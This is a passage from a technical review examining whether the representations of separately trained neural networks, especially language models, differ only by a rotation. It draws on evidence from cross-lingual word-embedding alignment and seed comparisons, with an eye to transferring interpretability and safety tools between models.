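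Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, on 1,456 English words. They compared Gram matrices using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 for proportional matrices; the version they used averages 0 for unrelated ones. For models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the way through the network, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The output tables alone score 0.64, so not all of the 0.78 comes from the layers. The score was still 0.72 after removing what two standard measures of word co-occurrence could predict, so shared word statistics don't account for the agreement either. The models' ordinary activations agreed about as well, at 0.76.

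A second score, Procrustes similarity, measures how well a rotation fits. It is the sum of the singular values from the fitting procedure, after scaling each model's set of vectors to the same total size, and it equals 1 for an exact rotation. Late-layer vectors from different families scored 0.77, compared with 0.40 when the words were paired at random. The random score is well above zero because a rotation in thousands of dimensions has enough freedom to fit partly by chance. With the best overall scale, a similarity of 0.77 leaves about 41% of the squared variation unexplained (1 − 0.77²), so a rotation only roughly describes the difference between families. Rotated vectors still had most of the steering effect of vectors mapped with the best linear map.

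Murphy and Brostow tested whether normalization explains why a rotation does so well. They trained four small vision transformers to classify images, two with LayerNorm and two with Dynamic Tanh, which replaces normalization by squashing each coordinate separately. They then carried steering vectors between these networks and the 23 language models, using either a rotation or a ridge map, and compared the effects. The rotation's share of the ridge map's effect was higher with Dynamic Tanh than with LayerNorm, by 10 percentage points from language to vision and by 3 from vision to language, though the smaller increase could be chance. If normalization were the reason for the rotation's success, the share should have been lower with Dynamic Tanh.

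Two things weaken this test. Dynamic Tanh permits coordinates to be reordered and their signs flipped, and these changes are also orthogonal. The language model in each pair also kept its normalization. Murphy and Brostow conclude that normalization can't by itself make two models differ only by a rotation. They conjecture that the missing cause is the world both models learn about.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

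In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. One precursor, *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018), reported that orthogonal maps aligned image networks trained on the same data, and suggested that shared experience and goals produce shared structure.

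The theoretical argument of Huh and colleagues leads directly to a rotation. It concerns an idealised learner that separates events that occur together from events that don't. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains, the inner products of its vectors reproduce pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / [P(a)P(b)] ).

If two events each occur 10% of the time and occur together 5% of the time, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. PMI depends on the world, not on the network. Two ideal learners, whose inner products are determined by PMI, would therefore have the same Gram matrix and differ only by a rotation. Real language models are not guaranteed to meet this condition, because their training allows their representations to differ by any invertible linear map.

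A theory that does cover next-token prediction explains a weaker kind of agreement. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial languages that share the upper levels of a grammar, which stand for meaning, but have different words and lower-level rules. The best possible predictor works upward from the words to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next word. If successive layers of a transformer carry out these steps, its middle layers should be the most similar across languages. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers, including pairs trained separately on one language each. The similarity was imperfect, as the theory predicts, because the middle layers also have to keep language-specific details for later use. They measured similarity by whether items have the same neighbours in both representations.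 A rotation would preserve these neighbours, but so could other transformations.

The main empirical criticism depends on that distinction. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with a model's width even for unrelated representations, and that picking the best-matching pair of layers favours deeper models. They corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairing between the two models' items and counting only similarity above the shuffled level. After this correction, the trend toward greater agreement in overall shape between vision and language models largely disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

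*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The paper linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible tree and counted the links two models shared. More capable vision and language models shared more links. But when a shared link counted fully only if its length also matched, agreement was weaker and its increase with capability flattened. A rotation would preserve those lengths, so these results are evidence against vision and language models being close to rotations of each other.

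Concerns about small-sample bias and searching for the best-matching layers don't overturn the scores for pairs of language models, because Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA corrected for that bias and compared layers at fixed depths. But their results give only limited support to the claim that scale drives convergence, since agreement increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

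The hypothesis has philosophical critics. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that a probability distribution over world events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection matters little for tool transfer, which needs the two representations to have matching shapes but doesn't depend on why they match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more relevant concern, that some measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations. If so, two models could agree on the prompts used to fit a map between them but disagree on the prompts a safety tool has to handle.

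### Adam and preferred axes

In practice, some of a network's coordinates have values many times larger than the rest, which shouldn't happen if the coordinates were arbitrary up to a rotation. Elhage and colleagues tested for this in a 200-million-parameter transformer using kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. Features spread over random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3, as in a bell curve. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

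The model doesn't need these special axes, since a version that Elhage and colleagues trained with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers performed just as well. The extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations. This pointed to Adam as the cause, because it scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients and so treats the stored coordinates as special. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam but stayed close to that value with stochastic gradient descent, which took about 16 times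 as many steps to reach the same loss.

A rotation can align two networks even if each has preferred axes, because networks with different preferred axes can still have equal Gram matrices. If both networks put the same features on their axes, the best rotation would only reorder the coordinates and flip some signs. Evidence from image networks is mixed on whether this happens. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that individual coordinates match at above-chance levels across seeds, architectures and datasets. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), however, the neurons of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones, except at the narrowest widths.

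Adam could still make a rotation fit worse by changing what a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that began with identical behaviour but had different rotations inside their attention heads. Such copies remain equivalent under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which differed by 56%. The copies no longer computed the same function, so undoing the initial rotation could not make them match. Ordinary training runs don't start as rotated copies of each other, so even gradient descent doesn't guarantee that they will end up differing only by a rotation.

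## When did orthogonal maps between languages fail?

Much of the best-known evidence on failed maps comes from methods that had no dictionary. A low score from such a method may mean that no orthogonal map fits the two spaces well, or only that the method failed to find one that does. These failures have to be distinguished because only the first should matter for neural networks, whose anchors come correctly paired.

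### Searching without a dictionary

MUSE, a widely used dictionary-free system, first trains a classifier to distinguish mapped source vectors from target vectors, while training the map to make the two indistinguishable. It then collects pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, uses these pairs as a dictionary, and fits an orthogonal map to them with the Procrustes formula. It can repeat this refinement with the pairs that the new map produces.

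Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested how much depends on the first step by replacing it with a crude dictionary of words spelled the same in both languages. They trained the vectors on Wikipedia with fastText, a relative of skip-gram that also uses fragments of words. The table gives the share of 1,500 test words that each version translated correctly.

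| English to | No dictionary | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |

The zeros for Greek, Estonian and Finnish occurred because the search failed. A far better map existed, and a dictionary that was very easy to obtain was enough to find it. The search was also unstable, and in about one run in ten these three languages did as well as Turkish. More text didn't help, since MUSE still scored zero with 1.7 billion words of Finnish.

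*Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 15 languages from many families and all 210 ordered pairs. It used VecMap, whose initial translations are guesses based on matching words across languages by their similarities to other words in their own language. *Two* and *zwei*, for instance, should have similar lists of similarities. VecMap scored close to zero on 87 of the 210 pairs. Starting the same refinement from 500 or 1,000 known translations instead led to no failures and better scores on all 210 pairs.

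A few hundred translation pairs are often enough, but a few dozen may not be. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) started MUSE's refinement from dictionaries of different sizes. English-to-Spanish word translation accuracy was 0.3% with 50 pairs, 81.6% with 500 and 81.9% with 5,000. For English to Russian, which was harder, it was 0.1%, 40.3% and 50.4%, so more entries still helped after 500 had been enough to prevent outright failure.

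Even so, no dictionary made orthogonal maps work as well for Finnish or Russian as for Spanish. Only the remaining gap could reflect a real difference in the shape of the representations.

### Distant languages

Patra and colleagues attribute that gap to etymological distance, meaning how distantly two languages are related. They found that the measured mismatch in shape between the languages' spaces tended to grow with this distance. An orthogonal map fitted on a standard 5,000-word dictionary correctly translated 81% of words from English to Spanish, 81% to French, 74% to German, 52% to Russian and 43% to Chinese.

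The requirement that the map be orthogonal, and so unable to stretch the space, explains little of this pattern. Patra and colleagues also built a method that encourages orthogonality without requiring it. Its best version reached 84% for Spanish and 49% for Chinese, so the gap between the two remained almost as wide as before.

Translation accuracy depends on more than how closely the two languages' embedding spaces match in shape. The same kind of orthogonal map reached 52% accuracy from English to Russian but 64% from Russian to English. Reversing a rotation doesn't change how well it fits, so on the same word pairs the fit would be equally good in both directions. Part of the difference probably comes from the vocabularies. Russian nouns and verbs change form with their role in the sentence, so an English word has many near-equivalents in Russian, and the map can easily return one that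 the test dictionary doesn't list.

Finnish and Estonian are agglutinative, which means that they build words by stringing endings together. Søgaard and colleagues suspected that this kind of word formation was a cause of failure. But complex word formation in one language can't be the whole explanation, because MUSE translated 30% of words correctly from Estonian to Finnish without a dictionary, though it failed from English to either one. Success seems to depend on whether the two languages form words in similar ways.

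How closely two languages are related only loosely predicts how similar their embedding spaces are. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2022) reports that Procrustes accuracy with 200 word pairs tends to be higher for languages whose spaces resemble the English one. By one of its two measures of resemblance, however, Tamil is closer to English than German is.

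### Different text and different algorithms

Two spaces can also differ because their training texts cover different topics. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on three kinds of text: proceedings of the European Parliament, Wikipedia and medical documents. They cut every corpus to 1.1 million sentences so that size wouldn't affect the comparison. From English to Spanish, MUSE worked without a dictionary whenever both languages used the same kind of text, and otherwise scored close to zero. Starting from identically spelled words gave decent results in many of the mixed cases, so these near-zero scores too were largely because the search failed.

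To measure how much a mismatch harms the map itself, we need to test it with a proper dictionary. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil vectors on modest amounts of news text and mapped them to English vectors trained on two large corpora, one of news and one of general web pages.

| Mapped to English from | English trained on news | English trained on web pages |
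|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| Ukrainian | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Tamil | 11.0% | 8.4% |

With several thousand dictionary pairs, changing the kind of text reduced accuracy by between a quarter and a third. A shortage of English text is an unlikely explanation, because the English web corpus, though smaller than the news corpus, had 750 million words, about 50 times as many as any corpus in the other languages. These maps were fitted with VecMap, which rescales both spaces as well as rotating them, so a plain rotation might have lost more accuracy. Without a dictionary, aligning with the English web embeddings gave zero accuracy for all three languages.

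Alignment is even less accurate on social media text. *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (Doval et al., 2019) mapped English to other languages using vectors trained on Wikipedia, web text and Twitter. With 8,000 dictionary pairs, accuracy was 39.6% on Wikipedia and 8.7% on Twitter for Spanish, and 22.4% and 0.2% for Finnish. This may be because people who speak different languages use Twitter to talk about different things. For example, the Spanish word nearest to the mapped *timeline* was *instas*, a reference to Instagram. But the Twitter corpora were also noisier and mostly smaller, and their vectors had 100 dimensions instead of 300, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of subject matter.

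The training algorithm also matters. CBOW reverses skip-gram's task by predicting a word from its surrounding words. When Søgaard and colleagues paired English skip-gram vectors with Spanish CBOW vectors, MUSE's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%, although the Spanish CBOW vectors performed about as well as skip-gram vectors on Spanish-only tests. Changing minor settings, such as the number of neighbouring words skip-gram uses, lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

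This drop was another failure of the search. In *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018), Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard removed the difference between languages by aligning English with English, using embeddings trained on two samples of Wikipedia. MUSE matched almost every word with itself when both sets of embeddings were trained with the same algorithm, but matched none when the algorithms differed, even though a linear map between the two spaces existed.

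When a dictionary was used to fit the map, a milder change of algorithm had a modest effect. Marchisio and colleagues compared their own implementation of skip-gram, which processed words in batches and used the Adam optimizer, with the original, which used ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Replacing their English vectors with ones from the original implementation lowered accuracy from 15.2% to 13.6% for Bengali, from 14.4% to 11.7% for Ukrainian and from 11.6% to 9.4% for Tamil. This loss of about two points is much smaller than the drop from 82 to 0, but it is more relevant to networks with known anchors.

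### Distance or undertraining?

Languages that are distant from English often have small Wikipedias. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) argued that much of the apparent effect of language distance comes from insufficient training. The same three researchers had stressed differences between languages in their 2018 study.

In an experiment that aligned vectors trained on samples of the Spanish, Arabic and Japanese Wikipedias with English vectors trained on the full English Wikipedia, translation accuracy rose with sample size for all three languages. Frequent Spanish words needed one or two million sentences to reach their best score, and rarer ones needed about ten million. In a second experiment, which tested vectors saved at intervals during training, alignment improved as training went on. The measured similarity in shape between the two sets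 of vectors continued to rise even after translation accuracy had levelled off.

The most convincing test aligned English with English. If only the difference between languages mattered, even a small sample of English should align perfectly with the whole. But a perfect match took about one million sentences for frequent words and five million for rare ones, which is more text than most small Wikipedias contain. A dictionary supplied the word pairs for these maps, so failing to find pairs doesn't explain the shortfall.

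They then tried to remove the differences between Spanish and Basque one at a time. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, in which a word scores 1 if its correct translation ranks first among the candidates, 1/2 if second, and so on.

| Training text | English–Spanish | English–Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
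| Equal size and similar topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same, with every word in its dictionary form | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The gap between Spanish and Basque shrank by more than half, but this supports the paper's argument less than it appears to. Equalising the amount of text closed only 0.040 of the gap, and matching topics closed another 0.008. Most of the reduction came from the last step, which removed inflections and case endings, and these differ between the languages. That step narrowed the gap because the Spanish results got worse while the Basque results did not improve.

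Other pairs fit the argument better. The gap between Bengali and Tamil fell from 0.101 to 0.031, and nearly half of that reduction came from equalising the text. Spanish vectors trained on about 400,000 words, the size of the Quechua Wikipedia, aligned with English no better than the Quechua vectors did. But both scores were below 0.1, so close to the floor that a difference between the languages could hardly have appeared.

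Distance between languages also appears to matter when text is plentiful. Doval and colleagues used web corpora in which Finnish had 2.8 billion words, more than Spanish, Italian or German. With 8,000 dictionary pairs, Finnish still reached only 19% accuracy, compared with 35% for Spanish, 32% for Italian and 23% for German. Chinese also has plenty of text. In *LNMap* (2020), nonlinear maps worked better for low-resource languages and a linear variant worked better for resource-rich ones. But the low-resource languages were also the ones whose spaces least resembled that of English, so either scarce text or distance could explain the result.

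Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard accept that undertraining is only "almost" the full story. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Undertraining alone can spoil an alignment, even within one language, but training on plenty of text doesn't make a distant language align as well as a close one.

### A map that fits some words and not others

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between parts of a space. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, looked for such differences by fitting a separate linear map in each neighbourhood. For each of seven words, such as *multivitamins*, they gathered every English word whose vector had a cosine of at least 0.5 with it, and trained a map on those words and their German translations. They also trained one map on all seven neighbourhoods together. They scored the maps by precision at 10,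 the share of words whose translation is among the ten nearest candidates.

| Test words near | *Multivitamins* map | Map trained on all seven | Neighbourhood's own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *multivitamins* | 68.2% | 58.3% | 68.2% |
| *antibiotic* | 67.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% |
| *disease* | 59.2% | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| *dinosaur* | 14.7% | 63.2% | 77.1% |
| *copenhagen* | 31.2% | 38.5% | 67.4% |

The map trained on words near *multivitamins* translates nearby words well and distant ones poorly. Nakashole and Flauger conclude that the true relation between the two spaces is nonlinear, so a linear map can only approximate it locally. But a map could fail this way even if the relation were perfectly linear. Words about vitamins and medicines vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a linear map with no orthogonality constraint mostly fits noise in the directions where they hardly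 vary.

The map trained on all seven neighbourhoods had anchors in each one, so a lack of anchors is a less likely explanation for its failures. In most neighbourhoods it scored not far below the local maps. Its worst results were in the neighbourhoods of names: *copenhagen* in German, *giovannini* and *gerardo* in Portuguese, and *kristoffersen* in Swedish. For *kristoffersen*, it scored 24% and the local map 57%. Most of the other neighbourhoods came from biology and medicine, so names were a minority of the training pairs, and the single map may have fitted the majority better.

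None of these maps was orthogonal. The German ones had roughly twice the overall size of a rotation in the same number of dimensions. A rotation can't stretch or skew to fit one neighbourhood, so it would probably fit each neighbourhood less closely but make smaller errors in regions without anchors, though Nakashole and Flauger didn't test this.

In *Multi-Adversarial Learning for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings*, Wang, Henderson and Merlo (2020) divided the English space into ten clusters and measured how well a single MUSE map translated the words in each. Accuracy varied between clusters for French and varied more for Chinese, where the map failed completely in some clusters. They trained the map without a dictionary or the refinement step, so a poor search for the map could have caused part of this.

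They then trained a separate map for each region. Among runs that succeeded at all, this raised accuracy into English from 22% to 28% for Turkish and from 15% to 18% for Japanese. It made almost no difference for French and slightly lowered the score for Italian. When Wang and colleagues refined each regional map on its own word pairs, the results were worse than with a single refined map, which they attributed to overfitting. A drawback of splitting the space is that each region has fewer anchors. More flexible maps in general have a mixed record. *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2020) notes that non-linear maps do better in many settings, but linear ones still seem to do better in some, such as Portuguese and English.

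### Is separate training itself a cause?

All these studies train two spaces independently and then try to align them. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) asked whether the spaces mismatch because the languages differ or because they are trained separately. They compared two methods on parallel text, in which every sentence has a translation, so both languages covered the same subjects. The first method trained skip-gram vectors for each language separately and aligned them with VecMap. The second trained both languages together, using each word's vector to predict the neighbours of both the word and its translation.

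| Into English from | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 26.3% | 65.2% |
| Spanish | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| German | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Italian | 64.1% | 71.5% |

Joint training almost eliminated the disadvantage of Finnish, so the differences between Finnish and English don't prevent the two languages from sharing a space. The jointly trained spaces were also more similar in shape and mostly less prone to hubness, the tendency of a few vectors to be the nearest neighbours of many others.

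The comparison is uneven, however, because the joint method learned from millions of words aligned with their translations, while VecMap had no dictionary. The Finnish corpus was also about a ninth the size of the Spanish and German ones. Some of the 39-point difference may therefore be due to a failed search or undertraining, and aligning the separate spaces with a good dictionary would have shown how much. Ormazabal and colleagues don't claim that joint training is the better choice in practice, since it needs translated text that most languages lack.

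*IsoVec* offers a compromise. Marchisio and colleagues kept the English vectors fixed and trained the other language with two goals at once: to predict surrounding words, as usual, and to take on a shape similar to that of the English space. The loss is

(1 − β) × skip-gram loss + β × shape mismatch,

where β sets how much the second goal counts. One version of the mismatch term fits the best rotation on known translations during training and penalises the distance that remains. In the hard case, where the English vectors came from web pages, this version raised accuracy from 10.5% to 15.5% for Bengali, from 10.0% to 17.3% for Ukrainian and from 8.4% to 10.9% for Tamil. A version that used no translations, and only pushed the overall distribution of similarities among frequent words toward the English one, raised scores of zero to 13.5%, 13.1% and 6.8%.

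The training text therefore doesn't fully determine the shape of a space. A small adjustment during training can recover much of the accuracy lost to mismatched text, which a map fitted afterwards could not do. Accuracy remained low in absolute terms, probably because the corpora were small. Marchisio and colleagues leave open whether the adjusted vectors work as well within their own language. This would matter for a language model, because its developers won't accept a worse model in exchange for easier alignment.

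### What this predicts for networks

Applying these findings to activations requires guessing how differences between models correspond to differences between languages and corpora. A different architecture is most like a distant language, because it changes how the model builds its representations. A different mix of training data is like a different corpus. Neither match is exact. Two English-language models with different architectures still learn from the same language, so their spaces may be much closer than those of English and Finnish.

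| Cause | Main evidence | Prediction for activations |
|---|---|---|
| No known pairs | Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues: near-zero scores on 87 of 210 language pairs, none with 500 or more known translations | These failures should not occur when both models run the same prompts. |
| Distant languages | Patra and colleagues: 81% for Spanish and 43% for Chinese with the same kind of dictionary | A rotation should fit worse between architectures than between training seeds of one architecture. |
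| Different text | Marchisio and colleagues: a quarter to a third of accuracy lost | Models trained on different data should align worse, especially on subjects that only one of them saw often. |
| Different algorithm | Marchisio and colleagues: about two points lost between versions of skip-gram | A change of optimizer should do modest damage when the anchors are known. |
| Too little training | Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard: small samples of English fail to align perfectly with full English | Briefly trained models should align poorly even when they differ only in their seed, and longer training should help. |
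| Uneven fit | Nakashole and Flauger: one map scores 24% near a surname where a local map scores 57% | A map with a good average fit may still fail on the prompts a safety tool is for, if the anchors included few like them. |
| Separate training | Ormazabal and colleagues: 26% for Finnish trained separately and 65% trained jointly | A model fine-tuned from the source, or trained to match it, should align better than one trained from scratch. |

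## Do two training runs of the same architecture differ only by a rotation?

A rotation should work best between two networks that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and usually the order of the data. In small models, a rotation removes much of the difference between seeds, but a substantial part remains. This evidence doesn't fully support McCann's claim that such networks compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

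### Carrying a sparse autoencoder between seeds

McCann studied two models. One is a transformer with two layers, 64 coordinates and about 104,000 parameters. It reads strings of three kinds of brackets and outputs at every position which bracket it has just read, how many are still open, and whether the string is valid so far. McCann trained five copies with identical input and output weights, so that only the layers in between could differ, and five more that shared no weights. The other model is Pythia-70m, a language model with 512 coordinates and nine publicly available seeds.

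McCann trained an SAE on one seed's activations, applied it to another seed's, and scored the reconstruction by explained variance. This is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always predicting the mean activation scores 0. McCann then fitted a separate orthogonal map at each point in the network, using one batch of activations, and ran the same SAE on the rotated activations.

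| Model | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, shared input and output weights | below 0 at every internal point | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Brackets, no shared weights | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

For the bracket models with shared weights, the rotation brought the SAE's score to within 0.025 of its score on its own seed, but that margin doesn't apply to Pythia.

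### What the scores leave open

The Procrustes formula always returns an orthogonal map, so the exact orthogonality that McCann counts as a finding follows from the method. McCann also reports that the map looks like a rotation drawn uniformly at random. On Pythia, its distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖, averaged 31.99, compared with √(2 × 512) = 32 for a random rotation. Because ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2tr(R), where d is the number of coordinates, this means only that the diagonal entries of R add up to about zero. A map that just reorders the coordinates, leaving none in its place, would give exactly 32. McCann's further tests make a plain reordering unlikely, but a map fitted between two unrelated networks would probably look random too.

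A high reconstruction score is also easy to get. On the bracket model, the SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 even on random noise that had the same mean and covariance as real activations but contained no features. A rotation could therefore score almost as well by matching only the directions in which activations vary most, even if it matched the wrong features.

McCann describes no held-out data and probably scored the rotations on the same activations used to fit them. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the results, since a rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 free parameters and the Pythia activations contain about 34 million numbers. But the scores don't show whether the rotation would work on a different kind of text.

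A stricter test compares individual features. McCann ran one seed's SAE on both seeds' activations for the same text and measured the correlation between each feature's responses in the two seeds. On Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and 0.25 to 0.44 afterward. McCann concludes that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. But a correlation of 0.44 means a feature's response in one seed predicts only about 19% of the variation in its response in the other.

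The bracket models also differ in how they reach their answers. McCann replaced each of ten components with its average output and measured the damage. After the closest weight alignment McCann could find, the damage in one seed correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage in another, although the models gave nearly identical answers. If the models had been rotated copies of each other, a perfect alignment would have made the damage match exactly.

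### Why did the decoder directions match?

Researchers often compare SAEs by their decoder directions, the vectors that the features add to the reconstruction. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and paired features by the cosine between these directions. On Pythia's middle layers, the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, even though neither SAE worked on the other seed. McCann attributes this to the encoders using rotated coordinates while the decoders match.

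That explanation is hard to accept, because an SAE's encoder and decoder use the same coordinates. If a random rotation separated the two seeds, it would also rotate the decoder directions. The best match among thousands of random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine below 0.2. Another possible explanation is that the SAEs all began with the same random decoder directions and training changed them little, but McCann doesn't state how the SAEs were initialised.

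An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning its decoder directions. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) froze these directions at random values in SAEs for image models, and two of these settings still reached explained variances of about 0.82 and 0.86. Li also confirmed McCann's more general warning about decoder cosines. When Li kept the decoder directions but shuffled their encoders, the cosines stayed at 1, but removing a feature no longer had the same effect on the model as removing its match.

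### Steering vectors and checkpoints

McCann built three steering vectors in one bracket model and added them, without rotating them, to the other four that shared its input and output weights. The results fell into three regimes:

- **Clean transfer.** A vector that shifts the reported bracket depth worked almost equally well in the other seeds. McCann attributes this to the shared output weights, which fix the direction that represents depth.
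- **Partial transfer.** A vector that suppresses the signal for an invalid string needed about four times the strength. In McCann's account, the shared weights fix only part of this direction.
- **"Inverted" transfer.** A vector that amplifies the signal for closing brackets had no effect on its own seed at low strength but lowered accuracy in the others by 0.183. McCann places this direction mainly in the part of the space that differs between seeds.

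McCann shows a larger effect in the last regime, not a reversed one, so the regime's name is misleading. On Pythia, where the seeds share no weights, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers all fell into this regime, changing other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of their own seed. The measure captures only the size of the change, so it doesn't distinguish disrupting the model from making its text more positive. A random rotation would explain why an unrotated vector doesn't have its intended effect in another seed, but doesn't by itself explain why the effect is larger.

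McCann says that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between seeds, but never tested a rotated one.

The same method can compare two stages of a single training run. An SAE trained on Pythia's third-layer activations at step 3,000 scored 0.91 at that step but −0.86 at step 143,000. A rotation raised the latter score to 0.73, still noticeably below the original score. This rotation was much smaller than the one between seeds, with an average diagonal entry of 0.72, where 1 would mean no rotation. The result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

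### From permutations to rotations

Early work compared seeds by matching individual neurons. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tested whether reordering the units of one image network could line them up with those of another. Some units had a single counterpart, while others matched only as groups spanning the same subspace. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared language models trained from five seeds on 100 million tokens and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) nonetheless reports that disabling such neurons significantly increases the model's prediction error.

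Reordering neurons is a special case of an orthogonal map. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Its columns have length one and are perpendicular, so PᵀP = I. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that restricting the Procrustes problem to permutation matrices gives the best one-to-one matching of neurons.

A network's residual stream can be rotated in any way without changing the network's behaviour. The neurons in many feed-forward layers can be reordered but not freely rotated, because these layers apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Swapping the two neurons before or after ReLU gives the same result, (0, 1). Rotating by 45 degrees before ReLU gives (1.41, 0), but rotating after it gives (0.71, 0.71).

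In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test whether a rotation matters for whole networks. They aligned one separately trained model with another, using permutations for the neurons and attention heads and a single map for the entire residual stream, and then averaged their weights. Without alignment, the averaged model normally performs badly because the two models' coordinates don't match. The table shows the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss as the weights move in a straight line from one model to the other.

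| Alignment before averaging | Image transformers (CIFAR-10) | Small GPT-2-style models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Permutations throughout | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Rotation for the residual stream, permutations elsewhere | 0.00 | 0.41 |

This is better evidence than McCann's reconstruction scores, because one rotation has to work at every layer and the result depends on what the networks compute. But Theus and colleagues tuned the alignment to make the averaged network perform well, and a low barrier doesn't mean the two networks are the same. A barrier remained between the language models even after tuning.

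In image networks, individual coordinates are also related across seeds, which would not be the case if the seeds differed by a uniformly random rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* found that the match between seeds weakened as the coordinates were gradually rotated. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a subtler relation in language models, where individual coordinates of the residual stream respond to similar things in separately trained models. One suggested cause is that a coordinate may receive most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons, which can themselves be similar across models.

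### Do different seeds learn the same function?

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the middle layers of two training runs must nearly match up to a rotation and a shift. If the runs produce the same outputs and their later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the remaining mismatch is at most proportional to √(2L + L²). The match is exact when the later layers preserve distances exactly, since L is then zero.

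Real training runs fall well short of the first condition. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. At the end of training, agreement between the seeds' answers to multiple-choice questions had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how closely the predictions of five seeds of each model size agreed during training. Agreement rose sharply while the models were learning how common each word is, then fell as they began to use context. Larger models later grew more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Agreement was lowest on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. A rotation might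 therefore fit worse on the specialised subjects that some safety probes monitor, such as chemical weapons.

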